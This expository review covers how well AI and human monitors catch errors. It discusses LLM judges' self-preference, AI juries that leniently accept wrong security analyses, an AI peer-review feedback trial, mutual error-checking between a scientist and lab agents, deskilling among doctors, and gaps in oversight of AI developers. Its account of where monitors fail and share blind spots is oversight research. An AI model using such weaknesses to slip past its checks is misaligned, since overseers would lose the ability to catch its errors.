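A judge might also favour work that resembles its own. Dussert cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2025) with 2,245 profiles of job applicants in 24 occupations. The AI evaluators favoured applications written by a model from their own family, regardless of quality, with a bias of 67 to 82 percent depending on the model.

Dussert found that none of her four judges scored its own responses higher, on average, than other models' responses. Phi-4-mini gave its own responses 0.895 and the others 0.940. But a judge whose responses were worse could score them too generously and still give them lower scores than the others.

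Another judge, Gemma 3, gave its own responses 0.849, while the other judges gave them 0.955. It gave the other models only about 0.86, so it was harsh towards everyone, although Dussert describes it as the most self-critical model. A fair test has to separate favouritism from the quality of the work and the strictness of the judge. With four judges and 48 prompts, this experiment can't do that reliably, so it's weak evidence against the larger bias that Xu and colleagues reported.

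### A jury that has the reference answer

If a monitor fails because it doesn't know the right answer, giving it the answer should help. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested AI juries that had reference answers. Three openly available models first analysed code for security weaknesses. A jury of three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, then saw the code, the analyst's reasoning and conclusion, and the reference answer. The jury classified each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the researchers compared its classifications with human ones.

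For the main model, DeepSeek-14B, the jury chose the right category 42 percent of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have scored 53 percent. The jury also scored below this baseline for the other two models. Its mistakes were mostly lenient, and it recognised only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses. When the researchers required quoted evidence from the code for each condition of a vulnerability, the jury accepted almost nothing.

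In one case, all three jurors accepted an argument that certain characters in a text would make a program write past the end of its memory. The argument was wrong because the functions that measured the text and those that copied it stopped at the same character. The jurors may have accepted the argument because it was coherent.

The task was difficult for people too, but they did better than the jury. An independent expert with the same material had moderate agreement with the original human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The jury scored between 0.16 and 0.29. These figures are uncertain because each analyst model supplied only 54 to 59 cases. The jury's models also all came from one company, so their errors may have been correlated, and the experiment didn't include a mixed jury for comparison. Li and colleagues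 expect newer models to make better monitors.

In a second test by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had to detect when a false appeal to authority had changed a model's answer, and it was right in all 22 cases. But the changed answers were always wrong and the unchanged ones always right, so a simple rule that compared the final answer with the correct one also got all 22 right. The monitor may not have needed the reasoning, so its score is no evidence that it could find a fault visible only in the reasoning.

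As monitors improve, human labels will become less useful for scoring them. If a monitor disagrees with an expert about a security flaw, the monitor may be right. Li and colleagues suggest settling such cases by running the reported attack to see whether it works. That is possible for many claims about code, but a criticism of a research plan or a medical judgment can seldom be tested so directly.

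## Evidence from working settings: peer review, laboratories, clinics and AI developers

Studies of conferences, laboratories and hospitals seldom have known correct answers to check against, so they rely on indirect measures, such as whether a reviewer rewrote a review or how often a doctor found a polyp. In a randomised field trial, chance decides who gets the AI system's help, so a clear difference between the groups is probably due to that help. Differences found in records of ordinary work could have other causes. The only randomised evidence in this section comes from ICLR, the machine-learning conference.

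### AI feedback on peer reviews

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested an AI system that commented on reviews before the papers' authors saw them. They randomly divided the papers submitted to ICLR 2025 into three groups, in which all, half or none of the reviews would get comments. This selected 22,467 reviews for comments and left 22,364 as controls.

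The system posted its comments about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review. It flagged vague criticisms that needed more detail, pointed to passages that might answer a reviewer's question, and suggested rewording unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the comments. The reviewer was free to act on them or ignore them, unlike in Wang and colleagues' two-phase design.

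Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4 percent of the controls. This 17-point gap slightly overstates the effect, because the 26.6 percent excludes 3,521 selected reviews that got no comments, mostly because the system rated them as good already. Even if reviewers revised none of those, they revised 22.4 percent of all the selected reviews, so the effect was at least 13 points.

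The effects on the later stages were much smaller:

| | Controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in review length | 7 words | 21 words |
| Authors' replies to the review | 807 words | 855 words |
| Reviewers' answers to those replies | 110 words | 116 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score before the authors replied | 7.5 percent | 8.1 percent |
| Reviewers who changed a score during the discussion | 30.6 percent | 31.7 percent |
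| Papers accepted | 30.8 percent | 32.3 percent (not significant) |

Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer replies as a sign of greater engagement. That may be right, but longer discussions aren't necessarily better, and the feedback barely affected the verdicts.

Two AI researchers compared the old and new versions of 100 reviews, without knowing which was which, to judge whether the revised reviews were better. They preferred the new version 89 percent of the time. However, the sample included only reviews whose authors had received three or four comments and adopted more than 60 percent of them, so it provides little evidence about the average revision. The revised reviews also tended to be longer, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research in which length strongly influenced people's ratings of peer reviews. The comparison also did not establish whether the criticisms in the reviews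 were correct.

One reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The AI system suggested asking how the method might be adapted to other visual tasks and what challenges would arise, and the reviewer pasted its two example questions into the review word for word. This gave the authors something more specific to answer, but the questions came from the AI system rather than the reviewer.

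In another case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the paper already had results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. This comment corrected a real oversight, which is closer to what a monitor should do, but such comments were rare.

### Testing the comments before sending them

The system made five calls to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two wrote comments independently and a third merged them. A fourth acted as a critic, removing comments that were petty and checking that the rest were accurate and clear, and a fifth put them in the right format. AI-run tests then checked that the comments:

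- made constructive suggestions
- addressed the reviewer
- did more than repeat the review
- had the right format

If the comments failed a test, the system started again, and after a second failure it sent nothing. It withheld comments on 829 reviews for this reason.

None of the four tests checked whether a comment was true. That depended on the critic, which ran on the same model as the writers, and on a rule requiring the system to quote the paper before suggesting that a reviewer had missed something. The rule probably prevented many false accusations, but it also explains why the system seldom commented on misunderstandings. The researchers had adjusted the tests and the system until every example in a small development set passed, so this result was weak evidence of how the tests and the system would perform on thousands of new reviews.

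Claude Sonnet 3.5 also counted how many of the 69,836 comments reviewers had adopted, and found 12,222, or about 18 percent. Thakkar and colleagues validated this count separately, but the same model had written the comments, criticised them and measured their success. The reviewer was the only independent check on each comment. The low adoption rate might mean that reviewers rejected many bad comments, or that they didn't read them.

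That check is less useful if the reviewer is also using AI. Naddaf reported in *Nature* that Pangram Labs, a company that detects AI-written text, judged about 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 to be fully AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, but if the figure is roughly right, an AI feedback system at that conference would often have been responding to reviews written by AI.

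### A scientist and AI agents checking each other

In the ICLR trial, the AI system checked people. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory where a scientist and AI agents checked each other. They worked together on three X-ray experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory, mapping how tiny rods had arranged themselves in a thin film. A lead agent took the scientist's instructions and divided the work among four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and displayed the results. The agents mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

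Luthra and colleagues kept every message between the scientist and the agents, and between one agent and another. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then traced each error:

1. Two AI raters label every message by its purpose, such as an idea, a finding or a correction, without seeing who sent it.
2. Two separate passes through the relevant messages list the individual ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. If only one pass finds an item, at least two of three further AI checkers must confirm it.
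3. The system links each correction to the message that contained the mistake, the message where someone first noticed it, and the message that reported the fix. At least two of three AI checkers must agree on each link.

For example, the scientist wanted the instrument to take measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was correct. But the scientist noticed on the map that the measurements still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The agent that chose the measurement points then found and corrected the fault in the program. The lead agent's check had not shown whether the setting had any effect.

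The audit found 392 corrections across the three experiments:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Lead agent introduced the error | 61 percent | 45 percent | 45 percent |
| A specialist agent introduced it | 28 percent | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| The scientist introduced it | 6 percent | 6 percent | 5 percent |
| Lead agent caught it | 47 percent | 41 percent | 48 percent |
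| A specialist agent caught it | 33 percent | 51 percent | 34 percent |
| The scientist caught it | 20 percent | 9 percent | 18 percent |
| The scientist caught another's error | 18 percent | 8 percent | 18 percent |

For the remaining errors, the audit couldn't find the message that had introduced them.

The lead agent's record is less alarming given that it sent 67 to 72 percent of messages, and so had far more opportunities to make mistakes than anyone else, and that it caught between 36 and 58 percent of its own errors. Over the three experiments, the agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors. The scientist caught 53 of the agents' 335 errors, or 16 percent, and the agents caught the rest.

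Counting corrections doesn't measure how much each one mattered. Between 32 and 41 percent of them only clarified a mistaken statement and required no fix. The scientist's errors were mostly slips, such as naming the wrong data folder or giving a figure that was off by a factor of ten, and the agents found them by checking files and measurements. The scientist was more likely to notice results that made no physical sense, such as orientations the agents' software had reported for places where the data contained no valid peak. These differences make correlated errors less likely.

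The scientist's share of the catches fell in the second experiment, mainly because the total number of corrections nearly doubled. The scientist caught 13 errors made by others, down from 16, while the specialist agents made most of the additional corrections. Luthra and colleagues suggest that corrections rose because the lead agent had room for less text in its working memory than in the other experiments. It had to condense its record of the conversation 21 times, compared with once or twice in the others, and the specialists often corrected what it said about their programs.

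The percentages cover only the errors that somebody caught, so the table leaves out any that the whole team missed. The study also had no comparison group, such as a scientist working without agents or agents working without a scientist, so it can't show whether checking each other made the results more accurate. It followed only one scientist at one instrument, and that scientist's habits may not be typical.

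### Checking the audit

The model that audited the agents came from the same family as the agents, so it might have shared some of their blind spots. Luthra and colleagues therefore asked two people and two OpenAI models to recheck parts of its work. The OpenAI models fully confirmed 84 and 79 percent of the correction histories, including who was responsible for each step. A person confirmed 18 of the 21 histories in a sample.

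Between 59 and 68 percent of the corrections involved at least two participants, counting whoever introduced, caught or fixed the error. The range was 58 to 70 percent when the researchers kept only the histories that both OpenAI models had confirmed, so the finding doesn't depend on Claude's judgment alone.

People and AI agreed less about the purpose of individual messages. On a sample that deliberately included hard cases, the audit's agreement with the two people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 and 0.48, about the same as the people's agreement with each other (0.47). The OpenAI models agreed with the audit much more closely, at 0.68 and 0.71. They may have applied the written definitions more consistently than the people did, but AI models may also share ways of reading a message that people don't.

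None of these checks could reveal an error that the whole team had missed. An independent physicist would have to reanalyse the raw data to find one.

### Loss of skill among doctors who use AI

The scientist could recognise an implausible result because they had long experience with such experiments. People who leave more of the work to AI may gradually lose this kind of skill and become unable to check the AI system properly. Colonoscopy is one of the few fields where researchers have measured this danger. Detection software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor withdraws the camera, and the doctor is supposed to find whatever the software misses.

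*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in just one study. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 points).

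A fall of six points in three months would be serious, but the software may not have caused it. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a change in the patients or the season may have contributed. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the same software, also urges caution about the result.

A Norwegian study looked at what happens when doctors stop using the software. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

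| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected this improvement to last, but after adjusting for differences between patients and doctors, they found that neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start.

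This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the interval around the before-and-after comparison runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. A fall of three or four points would be consistent with both the Polish and the Norwegian results. The two studies also measured different things, and doctors might start to miss small growths before they miss larger ones.

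The results for the inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, so the raw figure of 36.3 percent mostly describes the other four. The final phase also came about 17 months after the first, on average, and doctors early in their careers might have improved over that time through ordinary learning, which could have concealed a loss of skill. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and no group worked without AI throughout, so the study can't separate ordinary learning from a loss of skill.

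Early training with AI may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had learned with the software later got better results than those who had trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in their ability could easily explain the result.

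All these studies measured how well doctors work without AI, which is only one of the abilities a monitor needs. A doctor might still find as many polyps without the software but pay less attention when it is running and shows nothing. A clinic could test this with recorded examinations in which the software had missed a known polyp. These planted tests would show whether doctors still catch the software's mistakes while using it.

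### Who checks the AI developers

AI companies also risk losing the knowledge they need to check their systems, because they increasingly use those systems to build the next ones. According to Webull, a broker's news service, Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products and made its AI research significantly faster, though the company did not yet think Claude had doubled the speed. Anthropic rated the overall risk from automated research as low and said its models had not reached the threshold that would require extra safeguards.

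Anthropic also said it was less confident in this assessment than before, because its models scored so high on its most concrete tests that the tests could no longer measure further improvement. It deserves credit for disclosing this, but it was still judging its own models against its own threshold. An outside evaluator would need harder tests and access to the models to confirm the conclusion.

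Other kinds of evidence may become less reliable too. Taylor and colleagues examined five that overseers could use:

- how a model behaves
- the reasoning it writes out
- the activity inside it
- how it stores information
- training that encourages it to report honestly on itself

They recommend that developers monitor and report any changes that would make the present oversight methods harder to use, design systems that people can still inspect, and develop new methods in case the present ones fail. The interviews and published research they drew on can identify plausible ways for oversight to get worse, but can't show how quickly this will happen. Some of the experts interviewed worked for the leading developers. These experts probably know the systems best, but they also have an interest in how outsiders regard them.

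The first recommendation has an obvious weakness, because it relies on developers to report that they have let their own oversight deteriorate. The UK's AI Security Institute could check such reports only if it could see enough of what happens inside the companies.

Outsiders often can't tell who at an AI company is responsible for oversight. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* describes an analysis of who is in charge of particular oversight tasks at AI companies. It found no publicly named owner for several tasks, including pausing or restricting a model. One named role could approve a model for temporary use before an audit was complete, but the public record didn't show who could withdraw that approval. Companies may well have assigned these jobs internally, but an outsider who can't identify the person responsible has little chance of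 checking whether that person is doing the work.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and report the catastrophic risks of using those models internally, which might otherwise have been only a voluntary commitment. But Help Net Security notes that the public record doesn't show who carries out this duty. Developers also write their own assessments, so someone else would have to test whether they are accurate.

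*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking the people as well as the models. An auditor would find out whether a developer's staff still understood the work they had delegated to AI agents well enough to oversee it, much as an examination without software tests a doctor's own skill. If they didn't, the company would have to correct the problem but could not blame or punish individual employees. Without that protection, staff who feared for their jobs would have good reason to hide what they didn't understand.

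The auditors could also face pressure. In the proposal's example, managers want an internal auditor to keep quiet about bad findings so that a model can be released on schedule. The proposal recommends a review board, independent ways for auditors to report, and outside oversight of the auditors, who would have to keep renewing their certification. Company leaders have some reason to support these measures, since they too would suffer if nobody understood their systems, but they also want to stay ahead of competitors.

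An outside certifier could also be careless or mistaken, but it would still be an improvement if the developer had no control over its income or appointments, because it would then be free of the pressure that might silence an internal auditor. Someone could test the certifier's competence by giving it planted cases, such as an audit report that omits a known failure. The developer would have to be excluded from choosing these tests, since it could otherwise warn the certifier which reports to check carefully.
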